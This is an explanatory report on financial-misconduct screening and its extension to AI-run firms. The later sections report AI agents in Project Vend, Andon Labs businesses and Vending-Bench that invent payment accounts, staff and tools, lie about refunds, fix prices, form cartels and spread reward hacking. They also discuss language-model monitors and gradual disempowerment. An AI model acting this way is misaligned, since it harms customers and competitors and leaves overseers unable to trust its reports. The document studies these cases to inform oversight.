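Switching to another source of labels changes the bias without removing it. Dechow and colleagues warned that samples drawn from shareholder lawsuits, restatements or internal control violations also have selection problems. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* finds that the commonly used misconduct databases omit most relevant announcements, and that most of the events they include are unrelated to financial fraud.

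### Separating misreporting from detection

Selection can also hide a real warning sign. Suppose companies with strict auditors misreport less often but get caught more often when they do:

| | Misreport | Caught, if they misreport | Share with a fraud label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict auditor | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| Lenient auditor | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |

An ordinary model would conclude that the auditor makes no difference, although companies with lenient auditors misreport twice as often.

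Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, recommend a method called a bivariate probit with partial observability. It gives each company two hidden scores, one for its tendency to misstate and one for its tendency to get caught. In the simplest version, where the unexplained parts of the two scores are unrelated, the formula is:

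P(restatement) = Φ(βx) × Φ(γz)

Here x stands for the things that affect whether a company misstates, z for the things that affect whether anyone catches it, and β and γ for their weights. The function Φ turns each weighted sum, or score, into a probability. A company with scores of −1.64 and −0.43 has about a 5% chance of misstating and a 33% chance of getting caught if it does, so its chance of restating is about 1.7%. The researcher chooses the weights that best fit the observed restatements, then ranks companies only by their estimated chance of misstating.

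Barton and colleagues re-examined three earlier studies of restatements to show why it matters to separate the probability of misstatement from the probability of detection. But the method needs a variable that affects detection but not misstatement, or the reverse. For AAERs, the backlog at the nearest SEC office might work, because Halden's managers probably don't know how busy the office is. If x and z contain the same variables, the split between the two probabilities depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of Φ. Researchers can't check whether the split is right either, because nobody has a list of undetected misstatements.

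### When flags produce the next labels

The bias can sustain itself if an agency uses a model to choose whom to examine and then trains the next version on the results. The SEC's model for investment advisers learned from past examinations and is used to help choose new ones. Bauguess said such algorithms were becoming increasingly important in deciding which examinations to do first.

Suppose an agency can examine 100 companies a year, and 5% of companies misreport in each of two industries, repair and software. Out of habit, it starts with 60 repair companies and 40 software companies, and finds three cases in repair and two in software. If it divides the next year's examinations in proportion to the cases found, it will choose 60 and 40 again, and each year's results will seem to confirm the choice. If it concentrates on the industry with the most cases, it will examine 100 repair companies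 and find five more. The record will then be eight cases to two, so the agency may never examine a software company again.

An agency that keeps good records can avoid the first mistake by dividing the number of cases by the number of examinations. Three cases from 60 examinations and two from 40 are both a rate of 5%. Researchers who use AAERs can't calculate this rate, because the data don't show which companies the SEC examined and cleared. Even an agency with perfect records can't detect a rise in misreporting among software companies if it has stopped examining them.

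For company accounts, the loop is probably weak so far, because most of the SEC's leads come from people. It would strengthen if screens like those behind the EPS Initiative supplied more of the cases.

The remedy is to investigate some companies at random. Suppose an agency examines the 60 highest-scoring companies out of 6,000, plus another 60 drawn at random from the remaining 5,940. Each randomly drawn company represents 99 companies. If the agency finds two frauds in the random sample, it can estimate that the screen missed about 198. It can also give each company in that sample 99 times the weight of a high-scoring one in training, so that the training data more closely resemble the whole population.

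But sixty random checks are too few if fraud is rare. If 1% of companies misreport, there is a 55% chance that the sample contains no fraud. With 1,000 random checks, the agency would find about 10 cases and could conclude that the true rate was between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If the rate is nearer to the 10% that Dyck and colleagues estimate for securities fraud at large companies, 60 checks would typically find six cases and be quite informative.

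The checks also have to be thorough enough to find fraud. Reading 1,000 annual reports wouldn't reveal which customers were invented, and 1,000 full investigations would cost far more than the SEC could afford. An affordable compromise might be to confirm a sample of each company's invoices and bank balances. Random checks also impose costs on companies that have given no cause for suspicion, although being selected at random doesn't imply wrongdoing.

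A regulator of AI-run firms could start checking firms at random before it had a fraud screen, so that its first labels didn't depend on anyone's idea of what a suspicious firm looks like.

### Companies that write for machines

Companies also respond to the models that analyse their filings. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied this using the SEC's log of downloads from EDGAR. The paper counted downloads as machine downloads if they came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that had downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies that day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

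The researchers first tested whether companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process. Across about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports, when expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), machine readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher, a modest effect. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with readability, which suggests that companies weren't just responding to their popularity.

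Their second test concerned tone. In 2011 the finance scholars Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and many investors began using it in their algorithms. An older list from Harvard had long been used to measure tone as human readers perceive it. If companies were writing for machines, they should have started avoiding words on the new list after 2011, but not those on the old one.

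Cao and colleagues compared the third of companies with the most machine downloads to the third with the fewest. Up to 2010, both groups followed similar trends in their use of the two lists. After 2011, the first group cut back on words from the new list relative to the second. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the share of negative words, or about 50 fewer negative words in a 50,000-word report.

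The timing is good evidence that the list caused the change, since a general trend towards more cheerful reports would have affected the use of words on both lists. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside finance and weaker at those with a high risk of lawsuits, which fits the idea that managers were weighing the benefits against the risks. But the study doesn't show that the reports became misleading, because a company can replace a negative word with an equally accurate one.

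Cao and colleagues later added a test based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The SEC's download data ended in 2017, so they identified companies with many machine readers partly by whether their shareholders were hiring people with AI skills. After 2018, the tone of these companies' filings, as measured by BERT, became less negative than that of other companies' filings. They kept this result in the version published in 2023. It is weaker evidence than the word-list result, because a company can't look up which words BERT treats as negative and would have to test its drafts on the model.

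The study is about investors' algorithms, but the SEC has used similar measures. Bauguess cited Loughran and McDonald's article for the tone measure in the SEC's model for investment advisers. A screen trained on pre-2011 filings could misclassify the later change in vocabulary as a change in risk.

More generally, managers who know what a screen measures can adjust their filings to lower their score.

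### What to keep secret

Cao and colleagues note that people have an incentive to manipulate an algorithm's inputs unless its rules are completely opaque, which is the main argument for secrecy. Lewis may have had the same concern when he left most of the Accounting Quality Model out of his speech, though he didn't say so.

Secrecy doesn't have to weaken deterrence much. Halden's managers will worry about getting caught if they believe that the SEC compares their accounts with those of other repair companies and follows up on what it finds, even if they don't know the weights. Complete secrecy would remove this effect, and so would publishing a formula that showed them they were safe.

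Secrecy mostly harms companies that a screen flags by mistake. *SEC's Window to Figure out How to Tag Data has Shut* (Charlie, 2013), a blog post about XBRL, quotes an interview in which Lewis said that a mistake in a company's tags would affect its score and might make a review more likely. Lewis thought this was right because the company had given the SEC faulty data.

That is reasonable if the result is a letter asking Halden to correct a tag. It is harder to defend if the flag contributes to a formal investigation, because Halden wouldn't know that a tagging error had drawn attention to it and so couldn't point out the error. Investigations can do harm even without charges. Benefits Canada reports research finding that chief executives who disclose an investigation are 13.8 percentage points more likely to leave by the end of the following year, though some presumably leave because of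 the problem the SEC was investigating.

The SEC could be more open without giving companies much help in evading the screen. It could publish how many companies a screen flagged and how many of those turned out to have misreported, neither of which reveals what the screen measures. When staff contact a company, they could say which figure prompted the question, so that the company could correct an error early, and still keep the weights and cutoffs secret. Each letter would reveal a little about the model, and a company that received many might eventually work out part of it.

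### A screen that works loses its cases

A screen that deters misreporting is harder to evaluate because it leaves fewer new cases to test it on. Those cases are needed to check whether the screen is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match what happens. For example, about 5% of the companies it rates at 5% should turn out to have misreported.

Suppose 5% of the companies whose customers owe them unusually large sums are inventing customers. The SEC starts to check such companies, and most of the cheats stop. Of the companies that are still owed large sums, only 1% are now frauds, and the rest are honest companies whose customers pay slowly. A screen trained on the earlier cases now overstates the risk fivefold and looks much less accurate, although the checks have prevented most of the fraud it was designed to find. Retraining it on the new cases would make it give little weight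 to large unpaid bills. If the SEC then stopped checking companies with such bills, the fraud could return.

A fall in the number of AAERs is also hard to interpret. Companies may have become more honest or better at evading the screen, or the SEC may be bringing fewer cases. Thorough checks on both random and flagged companies could help to distinguish these explanations:

| Why AAERs fell | Misreporting in random checks | Misreporting among flagged companies |
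| --- | --- | --- |
| The screen deters misreporting | falls | falls |
| Companies evade the screen | stays the same | falls |
| The SEC brings fewer cases | stays the same | stays the same |

Even with 1,000 random checks a year, the SEC could need several years to tell whether deterrence had reduced misreporting. If deterrence halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the agency would expect to find 10 cases a year instead of 20, and a drop of that size could still be due to chance.

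## What would AI-run firms have to report for such screening to work?

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most operating decisions, with people as owners or overseers. A few small ones already exist. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, set up a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and later a café in Stockholm. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by sending emails or changing prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the shop's agent, Luna, decides what to sell and how much to charge. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

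A firm drifts when its conduct gradually departs from what its owners, its overseers or the law intend. Suppose Halden's owners have an AI agent run the firm day to day, and tell it to raise profit and honour the warranty. Each quarter, 100 customers make valid claims of $500 each. The agent gets a little stricter about paperwork every month, and pays 95 claims in the first quarter, then 85, 70 and 50 in the next three. Warranty costs fall from $47,500 a quarter to $25,000. The owners never asked for this, and it may breach Halden's contracts, but the accounts show only lower costs and higher profit, as they would if Halden's repairs had improved.

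No regulator is known to screen AI-run firms for drift, and there seem to be no published trials. The SEC's enforcement staff are examining what AI companies disclose to investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*), but that concerns companies that sell AI, whether people or AI run them. What a screen would need must therefore be inferred from the SEC's experience with ordinary companies and from a few experiments.

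### Failures that cost money and failures that make it

In early 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs restocked the fridge. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money. Its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one questioned this, it announced the end of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

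Later that year Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a second agent as chief executive. Its second *Project Vend* report (2025) found that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts. An owner who tracked only discounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The two agents were also ready to fix a price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

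The Andon Labs businesses have had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. In San Francisco, Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook after seeing a security camera image of an employee using a phone, according to Claw Times, which cites NBC News.

Andon Labs also runs simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a model manages a vending machine business for a simulated year, with suppliers that may try to cheat it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score is the average final bank balance over five runs, each starting with $500. Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.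 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that month's round with about $7,400, just ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000.

The balances do not record how Opus 5 behaved. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, joined or proposed price coordination, and broke 11 truces with competitors. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. Across six Arena runs, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds.

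A firm that behaves better can even end up with a lower balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May 2026, says that several earlier Claude models had formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and no longer did the other two things. It also earned less, so a screen that used only bank balances would have rated it a greater concern than the earlier models. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other internal simulations.

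It is uncertain how far these results apply outside a simulation. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, criticise Vending-Bench because its suppliers are themselves language models and can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. Some of the lying may therefore have worked only because the suppliers were language models. In their own test, an agent starts with $1 million and runs a fictional software company for 500 days, with fixed rules determining almost all outcomes. Only three models finished with more than $1 million even in their best run, and none did as well as a simple rule-based program. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.8, built up a large customer base and then lost every customer partway through. This loss can't be seen in its closing cash balance, but an income statement would show that revenue stopped.

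The failures above would leave quite different traces:

| What went wrong | In the company's accounts | Clearest record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal cubes sold below cost | low profit margin | the accounts |
| Refunds and credits in place of discounts | visible only if the firm lists all three | sales records |
| 120 eggs and no stove | lost in the total for supplies | purchase records |
| Invented payment account | missing cash, at most | messages to customers |
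| Plan for an illegal onion contract | nothing | messages between agents |
| Price-fixing | higher profit | messages to competitors |
| Stricter phone rules | nothing | changes to the handbook |

Annual accounts are good at exposing incompetence because it loses money, but profitable misconduct makes them look better. If models keep getting better at business, a larger share of their remaining failures will probably be profitable misconduct, so the accounts would become a worse guide to drift as more firms came to depend on AI.

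### What exists in late 2026

SEC screening depends on compulsory reports in a common format, measures comparable across companies, confirmed past cases, and investigators with legal powers. AI-run firms have some of each, but mostly not in a form a screen could use.

If Halden is a public company, it has to file a 10-K whether people or software run it. A private shop like Andon Market files nothing with the SEC. Newer requirements to report AI incidents apply mostly to the developers of AI models, and only for severe events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, generally within 15 days. These are mainly incidents involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report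 serious incidents, such as a death, major damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights. It has a similar requirement for "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring or monitoring workers, but the rules for those systems don't apply yet. Neither law would require a report about Halden's shrinking warranty payments or a cartel of vending machines.

Voluntary reports cover more ordinary misconduct, but whoever writes them decides what to include. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) is probably the closest thing to an annual report on the conduct of AI-run businesses. It covers seven real vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales, and consists largely of selected, anonymised excerpts. Developers also publish assessments of their own models. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, and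 TechFeed points out that the Arena results came out within days. Both could be accurate, since a model may deceive rarely in one set of tests and often in another, but nobody can rank firms using figures from different tests.

The richest source is the action log, in which the software around an agent records each message the agent sends, each tool it uses and each result it gets back. Operators keep such logs for their own purposes, and Chen and colleagues published theirs for every run. But these logs are not filings, and no standard specifies what they must contain, how long a firm must keep them, or who may ask for them.

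There is also no equivalent of XBRL for what agents do. Every company tags its receivables the same way, but one operator of AI agents might count a store credit as a refund while another counts it as a sale. Standard categories would need to cover close substitutes too, such as the refunds that replaced discounts in Project Vend.

There are still no enforcement cases against AI-run firms to serve as labels. But a researcher can simulate thousands of these firms and read every message, so a label of 0 would mean that somebody had checked for misconduct, which is never true of a 0 in the SEC's data. Such labels go out of date quickly, however. Between May and July 2026, Andon Labs tested three Claude models that differed in how often they fixed prices and in what else they did wrong. A screen trained on the first model's conduct might miss much of what the third did.

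Legal powers are less of a problem, because a firm run by AI is still a firm. Competition and tax authorities can demand documents from it as they would from any other company. Swedish labour authorities inspected the Stockholm café, and it passed, according to Fortune. Logs might make some cases easier to prove, since a message in which an agent names the Sherman Act and then proposes a price floor is better evidence of knowledge than investigators usually find. It is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's knowledge as the company's.

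### Who answers for the accounts

AI systems now help with the estimates and judgments that external auditors review, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance*. These include how much of an unpaid bill to write off, as Halden's managers had to decide, so an AI system may now be choosing a company's discretionary accruals.

On December 3, 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, issued a statement on companies' use of AI in financial reporting. *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives its title and date, and the fullest account is in Chinese, in 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). Hohl's main point was that managers remain responsible for accurate accounts and effective internal controls, and can't pass that responsibility to a technology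 supplier. He accepted that AI can make analysis more efficient and pick out unusual transactions, but warned that it is opaque, gives answers that vary, changes over time and can act on its own, all of which may lead to errors or fraud. He said companies should have people review more of AI's work until they have established that it is reliable. After that, they may stop checking every output as it appears, but must keep human oversight. He described excessive reliance on AI as a failure of human accountability.

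This settles whom the SEC would pursue if an AI-run Halden published false accounts. It helps a fraud screen much less, because Hohl applied existing principles and, as far as press accounts show, added no new filing requirement. Companies don't have to disclose how many of their estimates came from an AI system, so an outsider can't compare companies that use AI for estimates with others.

### Why a second record beats a longer report

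The experiments suggest that having an AI-run firm's agent write a detailed report on its own conduct would work badly, though it would be the simplest way to watch the firm. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent who made sure that prices were fair, it described a nonexistent pricing team whose work was "documented and audited regularly". When asked for names, the agent reasoned that it had no real ones to give, then made up four.

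More detail didn't make such answers more reliable. Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When the employee pressed for specifics, it invented the tool's name, inputs and outputs. A list of the agent's actual tools would have shown that this one didn't exist. Private notes are no more reliable. Claudius once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

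Andon Labs uses other language models to monitor its agents. Some read short stretches of activity as it happens, and another later reviews long stretches of the history. The company concedes that the real-time monitors often lack the context to tell whether an agent's statements are true. A monitor built on the same model as the agent can also miss the same problems. Anthropic found that its AI chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and attributes this to their common underlying model.

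A record made by someone outside the firm is better evidence than the firm's own explanation. If Halden's agent reports that it paid 95 of 100 warranty claims, the reader has only the agent's word, even if it attaches a page of explanation for each one. If the bank's own list of payments shows 50, the investigator knows that something is wrong and which 45 claims to ask about. The AQM made a similar check when it compared book profit with taxable income, since a company that invents a sale has to pay tax on it or leave a gap between the two figures.

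How much a second record helps depends on whether its errors are unrelated to those in the first. Suppose each record omits 30% of refused claims. If the omissions are unrelated, only 9% of refusals are missing from both. If one agent wrote both records from the same notes, they probably omit the same claims, so 30% are still missing from both.

For price-fixing, the second record could be the competitor's log. A message between two firms should appear in both firms' logs, so if one firm deletes it, the logs won't match unless the competitor deletes it too. This check is weaker if both firms use the same model and it tends to hide the same things.

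### A short filing and a sealed log

Putting these points together, a useful periodic filing could be fairly short. It might contain:

- the AI models the firm uses, with the date of every change to a model or its instructions
- counts of sensitive decisions in fixed categories, such as warranty claims received, paid and refused, with discounts, refunds and credits listed separately
- the number of decisions that took effect without a person's approval, and how often people overruled the agent
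- the number of messages to competitors
- matching totals from outsiders, such as the bank's count of payments to customers

With this data, an analyst would see Halden's drift in three of the four quarters, as the share of claims paid fell from 95% to 85%, 70% and 50%, and could check whether the fall began when Halden changed models. The analyst would still need the log to find the onion contract or the stricter phone rules, because nobody would think to create a filing category for every odd thing an agent might do.

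The log could stay at the firm, as Halden's ledger does now, if the firm can't rewrite it. To ensure this, the firm could run each day's log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. The firm would send the code to the regulator every night. If investigators later ask for the log of March 3, they can recompute the code and check whether it matches the one sent that night. A match proves that nobody has altered the file since then, but the file could still have been incomplete when the code was made, which is another reason to want the bank's list.

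### Cost, confidentiality and reach

The volume of messages is a serious objection to reading everything. TechFeed puts one simulated year of a single vending machine business at 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A person who spent a minute on each message would need 50 to 100 hours. At a dollar per million tokens, a language model could read it all for $60 to $100. But if it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, ten thousand firms of this size would produce 30,000 to 60,000 false alarms a year, about as many as all the tips, complaints and referrals the SEC received in fiscal 2025. Even Andon Labs, with seven machines, found that people could follow nearly all the customer conversations but not the reasoning and tool use behind them.

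That is a reason to screen the short filings and open logs only for the firms that stand out, plus a few chosen at random. The cost to firms would then be modest, because software they already run could produce most of the counts automatically. Very small firms could be exempt, but the exemption would cover every AI-run firm described above.

Logs also contain customers' complaints, suppliers' prices and pictures of staff, which nobody should publish. Publishing logs could also make it easier for agents to fix prices, because they could read each other's prices and plans. It might be better to keep even the counts confidential for some months. Ordinary companies' invoices and emails already get similar protection.

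The objection that such rules reach too far is harder to answer. A regulator that could open the log of any AI-run firm would see daily business in a way it never has at firms run by people, and the workers in those logs didn't choose to have a machine record them. Firms could also escape the rules by paying somebody to click "approve" on every decision. Counting how often that person says no would expose the crudest cases, but a careful overseer of a well-behaved agent would also rarely say no.

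One way to limit the reach of outside access is to separate drift that harms a firm's owners from drift that harms others. If an agent gives away too many discounts, the owners lose money, and they can read the log themselves without a regulator. The case for outside access is stronger where the owners gain from the drift at someone else's expense, as with Halden's warranty customers or the buyers who face a cartel.

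## Would comparing AI-run firms with one another reveal drift?

A regulator that screens short filings and opens logs mainly at firms that stand out will catch drifting firms only if they look different from the rest. Lewis made a similar assumption about the Accounting Quality Model, which was meant to show whether a company's accounts "stick out from the pack". How well such a comparison works depends on how many of the firms are drifting.

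### Five hundred firms

Suppose 500 AI-run firms each report the share of warranty claims they refuse. Honest firms refuse 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them refuse between 8% and 12%. Drift adds 6 points, so a typical drifting firm refuses 16%.

If one firm drifts, it stands about 3 standard deviations above the average. But each additional drifting firm raises the average, and a mixture of drifting and honest firms also has a wider spread. If a share p of the firms drift, a typical drifting firm's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is:

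6 × (1 − p) / √(4 + 36 × p × (1 − p))

A regulator could instead use a fixed baseline, which means judging every firm against the average of 10% and the standard deviation of 2 points that it recorded before any firm drifted. The table compares the two methods when the regulator flags every firm more than 2 standard deviations above the average:

| Drifting firms | Distance from current average | Drifting firms flagged by peer comparison | Distance from fixed baseline | Drifting firms flagged by fixed baseline |
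| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | probably 1 | 3.0 | probably 1 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 25 | 3.0 | 42 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.0 | 210 |
| 500 | 0 | 11 | 3.0 | 421 |

When all 500 firms drift, peer comparison flags 11 of them, because some firms always refuse more claims than others. It would also flag about 11 if all 500 were honest, so the regulator couldn't tell the two situations apart. If 450 firms drift, the 50 honest ones fall 2 standard deviations below the average, and a screen that flagged outliers in both directions would send investigators to them.

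Using the median instead of the average helps while few firms drift. If 50 do, the median rises only from 10% to about 10.3%. But once most firms drift, the median firm is probably drifting too.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies run by people have thousands of managers, but AI-run firms might rely on a handful of models. A flaw in one model could appear at every firm that uses it, perhaps on the day the developer releases an update. If 200 of the 500 firms used the flawed model, each would be only about 1 standard deviation above the average.

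Spreading firms across several models would help less if the models were similar, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models may become more alike as they improve.

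Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how closely the errors of small open models were correlated, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They converted such figures into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

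effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 500 copies to about 1.5. Even with a correlation of 0.40, 500 forecasters are equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

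*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77 on average, between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unlikely event occurs, every sensible forecaster makes a large error in the same direction. If two forecasters answered 50% to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

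Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise a broader version of this problem. They reanalysed the two sets of test results that Kim and colleagues used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, because the analysis treated every question that all of them got wrong as hard. The similarity appeared only after Jo and colleagues added other companies' models. The 500-firm example has the same problem, because a fault that every firm shares looks like a normal feature of the business.

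### Do they misbehave in the same ways?

Models seem to differ much more in how they behave than in the wrong answers they give on tests. *AM-Bench* (2026) placed ten advanced models in 35 scenarios designed to reveal harmful behaviour by AI agents, such as one in which an agent's goals are threatened. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62% of the time and Grok 4.20 did so 36% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever did. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses.

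In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures on how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. These examples come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
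| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The three Google models alone range from 8% to 63%, so firms using different models probably wouldn't all drift at the same rate. But every model in the table cheated sometimes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The averages don't show whether models cheat in the same situations. If they do, a single change in the market could push firms that use different models in the same direction.

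### Cheating that spreads

Firms that use different models could still drift together if their agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore broken the rules.

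Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the results cheated.

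Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was planted to cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents cheated 44% of the time if they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time if they didn't. If 30% of the 500 firms drifted, a typical drifting firm would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above the average.

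Business misconduct might not spread this easily. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate on the first problem to 12% instead of 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and competing firms don't normally show one another their work.

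Agents can still see competitors' prices and advertising, and some may share a memory or worked examples from the same software supplier. They can also see honest competitors struggle. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

### Drift through competition

Firms could also drift together without copying one another or sharing a model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose influence over society through many small changes, without a sudden takeover or a plot among AI systems.

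The researchers argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people's work. Workers can strike, consumers with wages can choose what to buy, and governments need taxpayers. As AI replaces human work, this influence weakens. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. Where markets already reward harmful conduct, AI systems pursue the rewards more effectively than people did. Companies then use their profits to influence policy, so problems in the economy spread to government. If all these systems drift "in a correlated way", the researchers expect people to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

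Halden's warranty could be a small example. If a competitor's agent refuses more claims and uses the savings to cut its prices, Halden's agent has to do the same or lose customers. Soon every repair company refuses 16% of claims, so none stands out when they are compared. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy might appear to thrive by the usual measures. A fixed baseline for profit or growth would therefore miss this kind of drift, and a regulator would need a baseline for how firms treat customers and workers.

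*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and Jedlička expects this conflict to change the course of events. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance may fail because companies will use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and policy. That is a plausible reason to expect weak resistance, but it isn't evidence that resistance would fail. Resistance also depends on people noticing the problem. A customer whose claim Halden refuses knows at once, but is less likely to notice that every repair company has raised its prices by agreement.

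### Odd eighths and lucky dates

Outsiders have in the past detected financial misconduct that many firms shared, which is some reason for optimism. The missing 4s in earnings per share are one example, and two older cases led to much larger penalties.

In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers on the Nasdaq market bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one and kept the difference. In 1994 the finance scholars William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths, the gap between the buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers. With odd eighths, the minimum could have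 been $125.

Comparing these dealers with one another would have revealed little, because nearly all of them avoided odd eighths. Christie and Schultz instead compared the quotes with what ordinary pricing should produce. If half of all quotes fall on odd eighths, the chance that 20 independent quotes include none is about one in a million. The true chance is higher because traders like round numbers, but similar companies on the New York and American stock exchanges had plenty of odd-eighth quotes. Soon after newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the biggest Nasdaq stocks abruptly began using odd eighths.

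The pattern suggested an understanding among the dealers but didn't prove one. Federal investigators used recorded phone calls as proof, in which traders pressured others who broke the convention. The Justice Department settled with 24 firms in 1996, and dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

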